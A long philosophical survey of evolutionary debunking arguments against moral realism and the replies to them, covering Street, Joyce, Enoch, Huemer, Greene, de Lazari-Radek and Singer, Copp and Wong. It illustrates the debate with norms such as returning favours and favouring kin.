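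So Street's argument threatens the epistemic authority of the norm of returning favours only for those who think the duty holds independently of anyone's attitudes. For others, the norm can keep both its epistemic and its practical authority. Its practical authority then comes from the agent's own values, and constructivists such as Street have to answer whether that is enough to bind someone with different values.

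Kahane points out that, oddly, a philosopher who switched from constructivism to realism might have to stop believing that she ought to return favours, although she had learned nothing new about favours. An evolutionary attack on a particular moral belief works only against realists, since others can accept the evolutionary explanation and keep the belief.

He also notes that Street can escape scepticism only if we are free to give up realism. Joyce thinks realism correctly describes what moral claims *mean*. If so, we can't reject it merely because it leads to scepticism. Joyce applies this only to morality, which leaves us with ordinary reasons based on what we want. But if he is right about what moral claims mean, and Street's realist opponents are right that the same is true of all claims about reasons, the argument would undermine every evaluative belief we have, including the belief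 that we have a reason to keep morality as a useful fiction.

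## How do defenders of moral knowledge reply?

Few people are willing to give up all their evaluative beliefs, so many philosophers suspect that the debunking argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where it is. Some deny that evolution explains our moral beliefs. Others accept that it does but think it led us roughly towards the truth. Still others argue that we can be justified in a moral belief even if the process that produced it was not sensitive to moral truth.

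Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, points out that defenders of moral knowledge don't have to show that selection made us good judges of right and wrong. Debunkers accept that our least controversial moral beliefs start out with a strong claim to acceptance, and they are trying to undermine that claim. Their argument needs all its premises, so defenders can block it by raising serious doubt about any one of them.

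### Did selection produce the beliefs?

Critics usually grant debunkers their evolutionary story. Isserow (2018), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, calls it a "how-possibly" story, one that explains how our moral faculties could have arisen from the advantages they gave our ancestors. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, ask whether it is likely to be true. Its mere possibility is not enough to undermine our moral beliefs, because an evil demon could also have given them to us, and few people give them up for that reason. The evolutionary story is more worrying only because it seems to have scientific support.

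Joyce thinks a sense of obligation evolved because it stops people from giving in to short-term temptations that would damage cooperation. Levy and Levy reply that people who build shelters or store food for winter have to resist temptation too. By Joyce's reasoning, selection should also have given us beliefs about what is prudent and about what the evidence supports. His argument would then count against those beliefs as well, including the belief that the evidence supports the theory of evolution.

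If humans had an evolved moral sense, we might also expect people everywhere to start distinguishing moral rules from mere conventions at about the same age. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his students found that American children could do this at about three. But Richard Shweder reported in 1985 that people in India moralized rules about food and clothing that Americans treated as conventions, and some later studies found that children did not draw the distinction until their late teens. Brain imaging has not revealed a single moral faculty either. Parkinson and colleagues (2011) asked people to judge stories about harmful, dishonest and disgusting acts, and found no brain area that was active in all judgments of wrongness and only in those judgments.

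These findings weaken Joyce's hypothesis without refuting it. Levy and Levy accept that selection could have put existing mechanisms to a new use, and people could share a moral sense while disagreeing about which rules it covers.

Defenders argue that Street's examples are too convenient. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, though neither belief has any obvious reproductive advantage. Some beliefs that would be advantageous, such as the belief that a man may kill his stepchildren, are rare. Attitudes to slavery and the position of women have also changed within a few centuries, too fast for genetic evolution to be the cause.

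Defenders add that the biological models explain behaviour, not beliefs, and do not always predict devotion to family. The biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1974 that Hamilton's rule can predict conflict between a mother and her child. For example, another month of breastfeeding might benefit a baby but delay the birth of the next. The mother is equally related to both, so she does best by stopping once the cost to the next baby exceeds the benefit to this one. The baby's relatedness to a full sibling is only 1/2, so it does best by continuing until the cost is twice the benefit.

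Street can answer most of this, because she claims only that selection gave us simple evaluative tendencies, which culture and reflection then developed, sometimes in very different directions. Levy and Levy respond that evidence for these tendencies is thin. Norms against harm, for example, vary so much in whom they protect that the only common element may be something like "Do not harm others indiscriminately", which any intelligent creature might think of. They also cite experiments on dividing money, in which people from different societies made and accepted very different offers. This evidence is less damaging to the norm of returning favours. People can disagree about how much to offer a stranger while agreeing that they should repay someone who has helped them, and the survey of 60 societies found none that disapproved of reciprocating.

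Even if culture rather than natural selection produced a norm, the debunker can ask whether culture tracked moral truth. Levy and Levy think it may have. People learn from one another in science and mathematics too, and the philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that people who are good at finding the truth tend to gain influence. His argument is hard to apply to the norm of deference, since the people with the most influence over it often benefited from it.

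### Can people reason their way to moral truth?

William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on morality and evolutionary biology, argues that reasoning can produce moral beliefs just as it produces beliefs in physics or mathematics. If a woman believes that there is a prime between 5,000 and 10,000, we explain her belief by citing her reasons, such as a proof that there is always a prime between any number greater than 1 and its double. Evolution gave her a brain that can follow proofs but did not push her towards this conclusion.

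Suppose that she also believes human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' dignity. If these features do make trafficking wrong, she believes it is wrong because she has recognized what makes it wrong. A debunker who insists that evolution must be the real explanation assumes that she could not have recognized this. But realists think she could, and the debunker's argument is supposed to show that they are mistaken.

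One answer draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that emotion usually produces a moral judgment and that people then invent a justification for it. In one study he cites, people condemned cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. FitzPatrick replies that they may have thought it disrespectful. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to moral conclusions, and mentions philosophers as a likely example.

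Street replies that selection has shaped the values we reason with, so we are only checking suspect values against each other. FitzPatrick objects that this assumes selection influenced nearly all our values, which he disputes. But the comparison with physics does not settle the matter in his favour, because an experiment can contradict a physicist's expectations, however natural they seem. The argument against trafficking depends on the premise that suffering matters, and it is hard to say what would contradict that premise if it were false.

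Shafer-Landau considers whether we could find some moral beliefs that selection did not influence and use them to check the others. Huemer suggests purely formal ones, such as that if one thing is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first is better than the third. Selection may not have influenced these, but nothing about favours or families follows from them. Shafer-Landau suggests more substantial beliefs that seem to give no reproductive advantage, including that we should be kind to small animals and speak truth to power.

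A debunker can say that moral beliefs that gave no evolutionary advantage are side effects of sympathy and reciprocity, which did. Shafer-Landau accepts that this is possible but says that debunkers must show it case by case. If they insist that every moral belief must have an evolutionary explanation, whether or not it was useful, their theory becomes untestable.

Shafer-Landau also objects to Joyce's comparison of natural selection to the Napoleon pill. The pill completely determines the belief, but selection at most inclines us towards certain beliefs, and we can sometimes overcome such influences. Some white Southerners opposed slavery before the American Civil War, although they had grown up in a society that defended it. Debunkers have not shown that evolutionary influences are harder to correct than cultural ones. But Shafer-Landau admits that a realist who relies on this reply needs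 future research to turn out in her favour.

### Could selection have led us to the truth?

Some philosophers accept that selection shaped our moral beliefs but argue that those beliefs may still be reliable. Hofmann (2018), in *Evolution and Ethics: No Streetian Debunking of Moral Realism*, observes that evolution produced the faculties with which we form beliefs but is not itself a way of forming them, and that justification depends on whether those faculties are reliable. Selection favoured eyes because they helped animals survive, but they helped largely because they were accurate. Moral judgment could similarly be accurate if people could detect moral facts and benefited from getting them right.

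Hofmann thinks reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, explain how people benefited from accurate moral beliefs. This is somewhat plausible, since someone who wrongly thinks he may ignore favours will face a lot of resentment. But people avoid resentment by agreeing with their neighbours. In Boyd and Richerson's model, punishment can sustain harmful norms as easily as useful ones, so this mechanism favours accuracy only if the neighbours are already right. Hofmann accepts that realists still need to explain how we have access to moral facts, but he thinks this is an old problem that evolution does not make worse.

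The philosopher David Copp argues that moral truths depend on what societies need, including stable cooperation and peaceful relations with other societies. On his account, selection gave humans a capacity to follow norms because it helped groups cooperate, and culture developed the norms further. People's moral beliefs would therefore tend to be roughly true, even though selection did not favor them for being true.

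Street objects that Copp relied on evolved intuitions to choose his theory, the same objection she makes to other attempts to identify moral facts with natural ones. If God told us the moral truths, we could learn something from finding that our beliefs matched them, but Copp's theory is not an independent check of that kind. The theory also does not fit everything that group competition would favour, since raiding can help a group spread but does not promote peaceful relations.

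### Third-factor explanations

Copp identifies moral facts with natural facts. Many realists think that moral facts are not natural and cannot cause anything, which makes it harder for them to explain why our moral beliefs match the facts. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, summarizes the problem as a coincidence between our moral beliefs and truths that do not depend on our judgments and have no causal influence.

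David Enoch offers a solution in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010). Two things can match although neither causes the other. A falling barometer does not bring a storm, and the storm does not make the barometer fall, but low air pressure explains both. Enoch looks for something that could similarly explain both our normative beliefs and why they tend to be true. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation. His argument goes roughly like this:

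1. Survival is good, at least to some extent.
2. So an act that promotes survival is good to that extent.
3. Creatures that believe such acts are good perform more of them and leave more descendants.
4. So selection pushed our ancestors towards believing that acts that promote survival are good.
5. By steps 2 and 4, the beliefs that selection pushed them towards tend to be true.

The third factor is that an act promotes survival. Feeding a child is good because it keeps him alive, and this same fact helps to explain why his mother believes it is good. The match between her belief and the truth is therefore not a coincidence.

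Knut Skarsaune argues that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection led us towards true beliefs, because people who seek pleasure and avoid pain tend to leave more descendants. If that premise is false, many of our evaluative beliefs are mistaken, and the realist should accept this. He concludes that evolution gives the realist no new problem either way.

In Erik Wielenberg's version, any creature with certain cognitive capacities has moral rights. Believing that one has rights also requires sophisticated cognitive capacities. If those capacities are enough to give a creature rights, then anyone who believes she has rights is correct, even if she holds the belief only because it helped her ancestors protect themselves.

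The main objection is that each of these explanations assumes a moral claim, when the reliability of our moral beliefs is in question. Hull's unpublished manuscript *Tracking the Moral Truth* identifies such an assumption in another version, by Kevin Brosnan. Natural facts can explain why people believe that cooperation is good and why cooperation promotes wellbeing. But to conclude that cooperation is good, Brosnan also needs the principle that promoting wellbeing is good, which no fact about reproductive success establishes.

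Darwin's bee-like people could argue the same way. One of them could start from the premise that it is good to kill one's brothers. Selection pushed her ancestors to believe this because it benefited the hive, so she could conclude that selection had led them to the truth. She and we would each say that the other's premise is false. If the argument would reassure people whatever they had evolved to believe, it is hard to see how it could reassure us.

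The best reply is that we can't check any of our basic faculties without using it. We believe natural selection made our eyes accurate, because animals that failed to notice predators died. But we know about predators mainly by seeing them, or by reading what people who saw them wrote. As Shafer-Landau notes, if we set aside all our perceptual beliefs, we could no longer show that false ones tend to be harmful. If we may rely on some perceptual beliefs when we check our eyesight, we should be able to rely on some moral beliefs when we check our moral judgment.

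Shafer-Landau accepts the parallel but rejects some of the uses third-factor theorists want to make of it. He imagines someone who has just been spun in circles and asked to point west. She doubts her sense of direction, so she needs a landmark; her feeling that west is to the left cannot restore her confidence. Similarly, he thinks someone who has refuted the debunking argument may use moral beliefs to support the reliability of moral judgment, but someone who is still unsure about the argument may not. This makes third-factor explanations of little use to the people who most need them. They can still help a realist who already has another reason to trust her moral judgment, because they explain how selection could have produced it.

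Shafer-Landau suggests that we may know moral truths by the same ability that seems to let us know some other things without observation, such as that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. If so, its success elsewhere gives us some reason to trust it in ethics. He regards this argument as promising but unproven.

### Does a blind origin remove justification?

Even if selection shaped our moral beliefs and ignored moral truth, the debunker still needs to show that we should give those beliefs up. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that philosophers have used "debunking" for several different epistemological attacks. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues more specifically that debunkers confuse two readings of their central claim. One reading is probably true but irrelevant to justification, while the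 other would be relevant but is false.

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova presents debunkers with a dilemma. If they give us reason to doubt only some of our moral beliefs, we can use the others to correct our mistakes. If they ask us to set aside all of them, we no longer know anything about what morality requires, so we cannot tell whether selection led us towards it or away from it. Either way, it does not follow that we should give up our moral beliefs.

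If the debunker says that we should trust a faculty only when we can show that it is reliable without using it, then sight, memory and reasoning would all fail the test, and we would have to be sceptical about almost everything. The debunking argument would then have nothing in particular to do with morality or evolution.

A defender of Street can answer that we often know a source is unreliable without knowing the correct answers. We distrust a belief chosen by a roulette wheel whatever the belief is about. Shafer-Landau himself describes someone who tells you that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, but who got the number from the American trade deficit. Once you learn this, you can dismiss his claim without knowing how many fish there are.

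We know enough about fish to know that their number has nothing to do with trade. To dismiss moral beliefs in the same way, we would also need to know that what helped our ancestors survive is not a guide to what is good. On realism, moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, but they may still be connected with survival. Whether survival matters is itself a moral question, which we are supposed to be leaving open.

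Street can instead rely on the number of possible moral outlooks. Shafer-Landau replies that some of them may not count as moralities. He suggests that someone who sees nothing wrong in betrayal or sadism is not using our concept of wrongness. If the concept settled three of Street's six judgments, only eight of the 64 combinations would remain. But a debunker can then ask why we should follow what we call morality rather than the code that the bee-like people follow under another name.

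Another reply compares morality with mathematics. Joyce thought arithmetic was safe from the evolutionary argument, because a mother who miscounts her children will leave one behind. Justin Clarke-Doane questions this contrast in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012). The mother's problem is that everyone has come home except Eli, a fact we can state without mentioning numbers. Believing that five minus four is one helps her because it leads her to look for Eli, and it would help her even if no numbers existed independently for the belief to describe. If the argument works against moral realism, it seems to work against realism about mathematics too.

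Few people would give up arithmetic just because numbers do not seem to cause anything. Shafer-Landau adds that truths about what is possible or necessary do not seem to cause anything either, though we know some of them. But mathematical knowledge is easier to defend than moral knowledge. The mother can check her sums by looking to see who is missing, which works whether or not numbers exist. We have no similarly neutral way to check that she ought to look for Eli.

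Street is also less troubled than Joyce by extending the argument beyond morality. She has argued that it applies to our reasons for belief as well as our reasons for action, and concludes that neither kind of reason is independent of our attitudes. It would be a problem for her only if it also applied to ordinary facts, such as whether there is a predator nearby. She thinks it doesn't, because we need those facts to explain why accurate perception was useful.

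### What would the replies protect?

Replies that appeal to reasoning work better for some norms than for others. Many people can explain why racism is wrong, and natural selection does not obviously favour that conclusion. Reasoning does less to support norms that people held long before anyone defended them, such as returning favours, because an argument that appeals to fairness still relies on our sense of fairness. A cultural origin does not necessarily make a norm easier to defend either, since people can adopt the rule of first possession to keep the peace without considering whether holders have any right to what they hold.

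Third-factor explanations can support a particular norm only to the extent that their moral premise implies it. If survival is good, it is good to feed one's children, and probably to return favours in a community where people depend on each other's help. It does not follow that one's own children matter more than a stranger's, so Enoch's argument supports caring for kin better than it supports favouring them. The premise also supports deference when giving way prevents a fight, but it does not imply that the stronger man deserves what he gains.

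Vavova's dilemma and the comparison with mathematics defend the possibility of moral knowledge, but they support none of the four norms specifically. If they succeed, learning about evolution does not weaken a man's reasons for thinking he should obey his chief, though those reasons may have been weak already. Critics who want to use the origin of deference against it also need replies like these. Kahane argues that evolutionary arguments against particular norms are incompatible with the sweeping argument against all norms.

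Defending moral knowledge does not establish a norm's practical authority. In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that we know many moral truths that do not depend on our minds, and replies to Street's criticism of realists who treat moral facts as natural facts. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane argues that even if Williamson is right, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

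## Does worldwide agreement still count as evidence?

If moral knowledge is possible, other people's moral beliefs may be evidence of what is right, just as their reports are evidence of the weather where they live. A woman who knew only her own village might wonder whether its contempt for ingratitude was a local custom. If she found the same contempt in every society she visited, she would probably become more confident that people ought to return favours. Whether that added confidence is justified depends on why the societies agree.

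### Ten witnesses

Suppose ten societies approve of returning favours, and we treat each as a witness to whether the norm is correct. If each had an 80 per cent chance of adopting the norm if it is correct, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the societies reached their views independently, we multiply the ratios, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Even someone who started out thinking the odds were 100 to 1 against the norm should end up thinking they are about 10 to 1 in favour.

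If one pressure, such as the advantage of having neighbours who will help again, produced the norm in all ten societies, their agreement counts as at most one piece of evidence, like the same agency report printed in ten newspapers. If the pressure was twice as likely to produce the norm when the norm is correct as when it is not, the agreement favours the norm by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. If the pressure would have produced the norm either way, the ratio is 1, and the agreement should not change anyone's mind. Joyce and Street in effect claim that the ratio for a realist is 1. Third-factor theorists think it is higher, but they need a moral premise to justify this.

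We are seldom sure that a single pressure was responsible, but a slight suspicion does most of the damage. Let q be the chance that one pressure, indifferent to whether the norm is correct, gave it to all ten societies, and suppose that otherwise they judged independently. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then

(q + (1 − q) × 0.8¹⁰) / (q + (1 − q) × 0.4¹⁰).

If there is no chance of a common cause (q = 0), this ratio is 1,024. It falls to about 12 if q is 1 in 100, and to just under 2 if q is 1 in 10. Ten independent societies would all adopt a mistaken norm only about once in 10,000 times, so if the norm is mistaken, even an unlikely common cause is a much better explanation of their agreement.

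Agreement among more societies can be weaker evidence. If sixty independent societies each had an 80 per cent chance of adopting a correct norm, the chance that all of them would adopt it would be only about 1 in 650,000. If they were unanimous, we should therefore suspect a common cause even if the norm were correct, and with q at 1 in 100 their agreement would be almost no evidence that it was. The result would be different if each society were nearly infallible, but the long acceptance of slavery makes that hard to believe. Sampling societies from around the world, as the survey of 60 societies did, guards against borrowing but not against pressures that acted on every society.

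Many realists think basic moral truths are necessary, and they may object that it makes no sense to ask what people would have believed if those truths had been different. But arithmetical truths are necessary too, and a student unsure of a sum can still learn something if ten classmates got the same answer, though much less if they all copied it from the same book.

Constructivists reach a different conclusion. If selection helped to determine what is valuable for us, as Street thinks, then finding an attitude everywhere is some evidence about what is valuable for the people who have it, though the attitude might not survive their scrutiny.

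### A recent agreement

Agreement would be better evidence if no shared pressure seemed able to produce it. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, thinks the spread of liberal values is such a case. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. He notes that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote.

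Huemer argues that natural selection cannot explain the spread of liberal values. If these values had always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never did, selection explains only the illiberal values that came before them, and a liberal realist can welcome that explanation. If they began to help recently, liberals must have had more children than their opponents. But attitudes to race in the United States changed within a few decades, and Huemer sees no reason to think that racists started having fewer children in the 1960s.

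Culture can change that fast, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction, and why they changed on war, torture, slavery and votes for women at about the same time. He answers that people have a weak ability to recognize moral truths by reasoning. In each generation, a few people recognize slightly more than their neighbours, and society gradually follows them. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but excluded atheists, and later reformers included them. Huemer compares this with science. The ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois gave different accounts of how the earth was formed, but astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree.

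Huemer therefore doesn't expect early societies to have agreed about morality, and he gives little weight to their agreement when they did. He thinks the idea that one's own children matter more than other people looks like an evolved bias. On his account, the fact that people everywhere favour their kin does not support this idea.

Antirealists reply that the societies that became liberal did not do so independently either. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations. Many countries also became richer, healthier and better educated over the same period, and lived through the same world wars. Trade and industry gave them similar problems, which similar rules could solve. Slavery is a difficult case for Huemer, because people knew the arguments against it long before they abolished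 it. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative.

Cofnas thinks that liberal values have spread because many people benefit from adopting them, and because prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier to empathize with others. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, also attributes the change to wealth, and doubts that opinions vary any less now than they did thousands of years ago. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes the more general point that people can come to agree through causes unrelated to good reasoning. A realist would have to show that they agreed for the right reasons.

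Reasoning presumably played some part in extending moral concern to outsiders. People who already respected the interests of their own tribe came to believe that insiders and outsiders did not differ in any relevant way. Realists can ask where this belief came from, since it is not a truth of logic. Antirealists answer that people dislike being inconsistent. Someone who condemns dogfighting but eats factory-farmed meat will feel some pressure to name a difference between the two practices or change her mind. But she could also become consistent by ceasing to object to dogfighting, so a desire for consistency cannot by itself explain why moral concern expanded.

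The histories of these countries overlap so much that their agreement is closer to one testimony than to two hundred. That testimony may still be worth something, because slavery and the exclusion of women became harder to defend once slaves and women could make themselves heard and tell others what they had suffered. If anything is relevant to whether a practice is wrong, it is what the practice is like for those who suffer it. A debunker can answer that evolution also produced our conviction that this is relevant, so the convergence will not persuade anyone who doubts all moral beliefs. But it does give someone who trusts some of them a reason to prefer recent views about slavery to Aristotle's.

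### Debunking some norms and sparing others

Huemer uses evolution to cast doubt on illiberal beliefs while defending liberal ones. This strategy, called selective debunking, appeals especially to consequentialists, who think an act's rightness depends only on its outcome. Their opponents, deontologists, think some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome.

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that deontology is largely a rationalization of emotional reactions, and that consequentialist judgments come from more "cognitive" processes. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but they would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene had found that thinking about cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. An evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors faced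 the danger of being pushed or hit by other people, but never encountered trolleys. Greene describes his argument as speculative.

Greene makes a similar argument about punishment. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering does no good. In *Moral tribes*, he says it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if this were true and also matched the feelings that selection gave us to stabilize cooperation. Dale and Saad mention two other selective arguments. Isaac Wiegman argues that anger evolved because of the effects of revenge, such as deterring further attacks, but makes revenge seem worthwhile apart from its effects. Anger is therefore poor evidence that punishment has any value beyond what it achieves. François Jaquet thinks that speciesism, the view that human interests count for more than the similar interests of other animals, comes largely from tribalism,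 our tendency to favour our own group.

The most ambitious selective argument is in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). Sidgwick had found it equally convincing that each of us should pursue our own good and that no one's good matters more than anyone else's, a principle known as universal benevolence. These principles can conflict, and he could not see how reason could choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that evolution can decide between them. Selection explains why we give priority to ourselves and our relatives, but a disposition to care equally about strangers would not have helped anyone leave more descendants. They conclude that we grasp universal benevolence through a general ability to reason, which selection favoured because it was useful for other things.

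They judge an intuition by three tests: whether it seems self-evident after careful reflection, whether other careful thinkers independently agree, and whether we lack a plausible explanation of it that doesn't depend on its truth. The last two tests can give different results. When nearly everyone agrees, we should look for a common cause, and if we find one, the agreement was not independent.

### Can selective debunking stay selective?

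Selim Berker objects that Greene's psychological findings contribute nothing substantial to his argument. Suppose people object to pushing the man because the harm is close and physical. This discredits their reaction only if closeness makes no moral difference, and a brain scan cannot establish that. People who already have the intuition that closeness is irrelevant don't need the scan, and it gives everyone else no reason to agree with them.

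Regina Rini argues that this need for a moral premise leads to a regress. To say that a psychological process is a bad guide to morality, we have to make a moral judgment. That judgment also has a psychological origin, and we need another moral judgment to decide whether that origin is any better. A debunker who keeps checking origins will eventually either trust some judgment without checking its origin or distrust them all. Wiegman's argument relies less on moral premises than Greene's, because its main claim is that anger would make revenge seem valuable in itself whether or not it was. But the same reasoning applies to other feelings, including sympathy.

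In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) accepts de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claims about what evolution can explain but argues that their position still fails. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't tell us what anyone's good is. A doctor with two patients and one dose of painkiller cannot apply the principle unless she believes that pain is bad. That belief is perhaps the easiest of all our evaluative beliefs to explain by natural selection. As Street remarks, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. The only ideas of a good life left would be ones that selection could hardly have favoured, such as celibate communion with God.

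De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if we can debunk every theory of well-being, debunking gives us no reason to favor one over another. Kahane thinks this misunderstands what debunking does. If the members of a cult disagree about what makes their leader great, and then learn that they were all brainwashed into admiring him, they should not go back to their disagreement, because they have lost their reason to think he is great at all.

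We could defend the belief that pain is bad by saying that reason independently confirms it, that we may rely on our firmest convictions even when evolution produced them, or that realism is false. But a mother could use any of these arguments to defend giving priority to her own children. Kahane concludes that utilitarians should stop using evolution against their opponents.

Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that their argument discredits egoism. Selection would favour a mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives, and pure egoism is as far from this as pure impartiality is. He also questions their evidence of agreement. They cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers to support universal benevolence, but these traditions' principles of beneficence mostly depend on people's roles or on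 reciprocity. An egoist could point out that the same traditions allow some degree of self-love.

Crisp has nevertheless become more sympathetic to their preference for impartiality. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason and another whose inhabitants willingly sacrifice their own good for others. The first group seems to him more clearly irrational. This argument relies on reflection about cases, and it would be just as good if we knew nothing about evolution.

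Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that universal benevolence is open to debunking too. Cofnas presents selective debunkers with a dilemma. He holds that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs, including those for partiality, are speculative "how-possibly" stories. If such stories are not enough to discredit a belief, partiality is safe. If they are enough, a critic needs only a plausible account of how people could have come to believe in universal benevolence even if it were false, and Cofnas proposes one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that some speculations are better supported than others, and Hamilton's rule does have far more evidence behind it than any account of belief in universal benevolence. But that evidence mostly concerns behaviour, and the evidence for an evolutionary explanation of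 pain avoidance is even stronger.

### Are the most universal norms the most exposed?

These arguments suggest that the more nearly universal a norm is, the more vulnerable it is to debunking, and that the norms that survive debunking are seldom universal. We should expect this, because a norm's universality is part of Street's evidence that selection produced it, and selective debunkers spare only beliefs they cannot explain this way. Universal benevolence, equal concern for animals and the rejection of retribution have all had defenders in several places, but no survey has found any of them to be the norm nearly everywhere.

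The pattern has exceptions. A local norm can have a discreditable origin, as when a king imposes a religion on his subjects. A belief can also be universal because of selection without being doubtful, as simple arithmetic shows. The belief that pain is bad is one of the evaluative beliefs most exposed to evolutionary debunking, and also one of the last that anyone would give up. Anyone who keeps it accepts that this exposure alone does not settle whether a belief is justified.

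Respect for prior possession is the most widespread of the four running examples. The opposite rule would have been equally stable, so agreement on this one is good evidence that societies do better with some rule about who keeps what, but very weak evidence that the first holder has a moral claim.

Favouring kin is almost as vulnerable to debunking, and both Huemer and de Lazari-Radek and Singer reject it. They still accept caring for one's children, which impartial principles also support because parents are usually best placed to do it. Favouring kin conflicts with those principles when a father can save either his own child from a minor injury or a stranger's child from a serious one. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would say we owe our own children something extra, but many of them would say so because they are parents, or had parents, with the feelings that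 Hamilton's rule predicts.

Returning favours is in a similar position. An impartial view supports the practice because people help each other more when they can expect help in return. But suppose a man has one empty seat in his car during a flood, and must choose between a neighbour who once helped him and a stranger in greater danger. The feeling that he owes the seat to his neighbour gains little support from being shared by people everywhere, since reciprocity would explain the feeling whether or not it was correct.

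Deference to superiors does not fit the pattern, because it is the least widespread of the four and probably the most suspect. Agreement among a chief's subjects adds little evidence for the norm, because the chief had the motive and the power to promote it. The foragers who resisted would-be leaders had no chief to please, though they too had a stake in the question.

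## Can a norm's social function give it authority?

However many societies accept deference to chiefs, a critic can still ask what it does for the people who live under it. Some philosophers think every moral norm can be tested this way, because morality has a function and a moral code can serve it well or badly. Similarly, a heart that pumps poorly is a bad heart, even if every patient on the ward has one like it.

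However, the fact that a thumbscrew is good at causing pain does not imply that anyone ought to use it. Similarly, a norm that serves its function well has authority over us only if that function matters to us or ought to. Functional theories of morality differ mainly in how they try to meet this condition.

### Copp: what a society needs

David Copp's theory, which Street criticized for relying on evolved intuitions, is the most exact of these theories. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp argues that the proposition "Torture is wrong" is true if the standard "Do not torture anyone!" has the right status. The standard itself can be neither true nor false. He treats etiquette the same way, holding that it is rude to wear a hat indoors if local custom forbids it and following such customs makes social life more comfortable.

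The right status for a moral standard depends on what a society needs. People who live together have to get along, cope with shared difficulties and cooperate well enough to meet their needs, and Copp thinks they cannot do this without a shared moral code. Copp (1995) originally held that a code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it. He later preferred a simpler version, on which the justified code is the one whose general acceptance would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values. If that code prohibits theft, theft is wrong. The simpler version avoids a possible regress, since a standard of rational choice would itself need justification.

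On Copp's view, a moral code can be justified even if nobody chooses it or likes it. He imagines a society that firmly rejects birth control, although a code permitting it would serve the society's needs better, and he holds that this society is mistaken. He also ignores a society's existing moral values when he compares codes, so a code doesn't gain support merely because people already believe in it.

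On this theory, wrongness is relative to a society, much as weight is relative to a gravitational field. Whether any rule would serve the needs of every society is an empirical question. Copp is cautious about the answer but finds the case for some universal rules plausible. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, he maintains that some acts are simply wrong.

Spencer and Wilson looked to evolution for their moral standard, but Copp's standard would be the same even if morality had appeared last century. Under it, the justified code could omit a rule that kept foragers alive and include one that no society has ever tried.

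### Wong: more than one adequate morality

David Wong, who commented on the survey of 60 societies, defends a functional theory in *Natural Moralities* (2006). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he starts from what he calls moral ambivalence. We disagree with someone about a serious moral question, see that her view is reasonable, and become less sure that ours is the only right one. Often both sides accept the same values but rank them differently, as one tradition may put community first and another individual rights.

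Wong explains this by what morality is for. It has to sustain cooperation and also help individuals to flourish, and human nature limits how any code can do both. He derives several constraints:

1. A morality must include a norm of reciprocity, because self-interest is too deep in us for cooperation to rest on pure altruism.
2. It must support close personal relations such as those in a family, along with special duties to particular people. To plan and act effectively, a person needs self-esteem and a reasonably settled identity, and she develops these largely through the people who bring her up.
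3. Human beings in general must be capable of acting on its reasons.
4. It must value accommodation, which includes trying to live peacefully with people whose morality is different.

These constraints rule out many moral codes but allow several. Within those limits, the norms a group accepts determine what is morally true for its members. Wong therefore rejects both the view that there is one true morality and the view that whatever a society accepts is right for it.

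Two of our four norms, returning favours and favouring kin, follow almost directly. This support does not depend on how many societies agree, so learning that natural selection explains the agreement does not weaken it. The support is limited, though, since the argument from upbringing justifies a parent's devotion to her child much better than it justifies giving a job to a cousin.

Wong uses evolution as evidence about the people who have to live by a moral code. He thinks natural selection gave us a range of motives from selfish to altruistic, but he does not infer that we ought to act on them. These motives limit what a code can demand of us but don't determine what it should aim for.

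The constraints are only as well supported as the account of human nature behind them. The reviewer points out that Mahayana Buddhists think everyone can completely overcome self-interest through disciplines such as meditation. If they are right, the argument for reciprocity is weaker, though a norm that binds ordinary people might still be necessary during the long period before most of them succeed.

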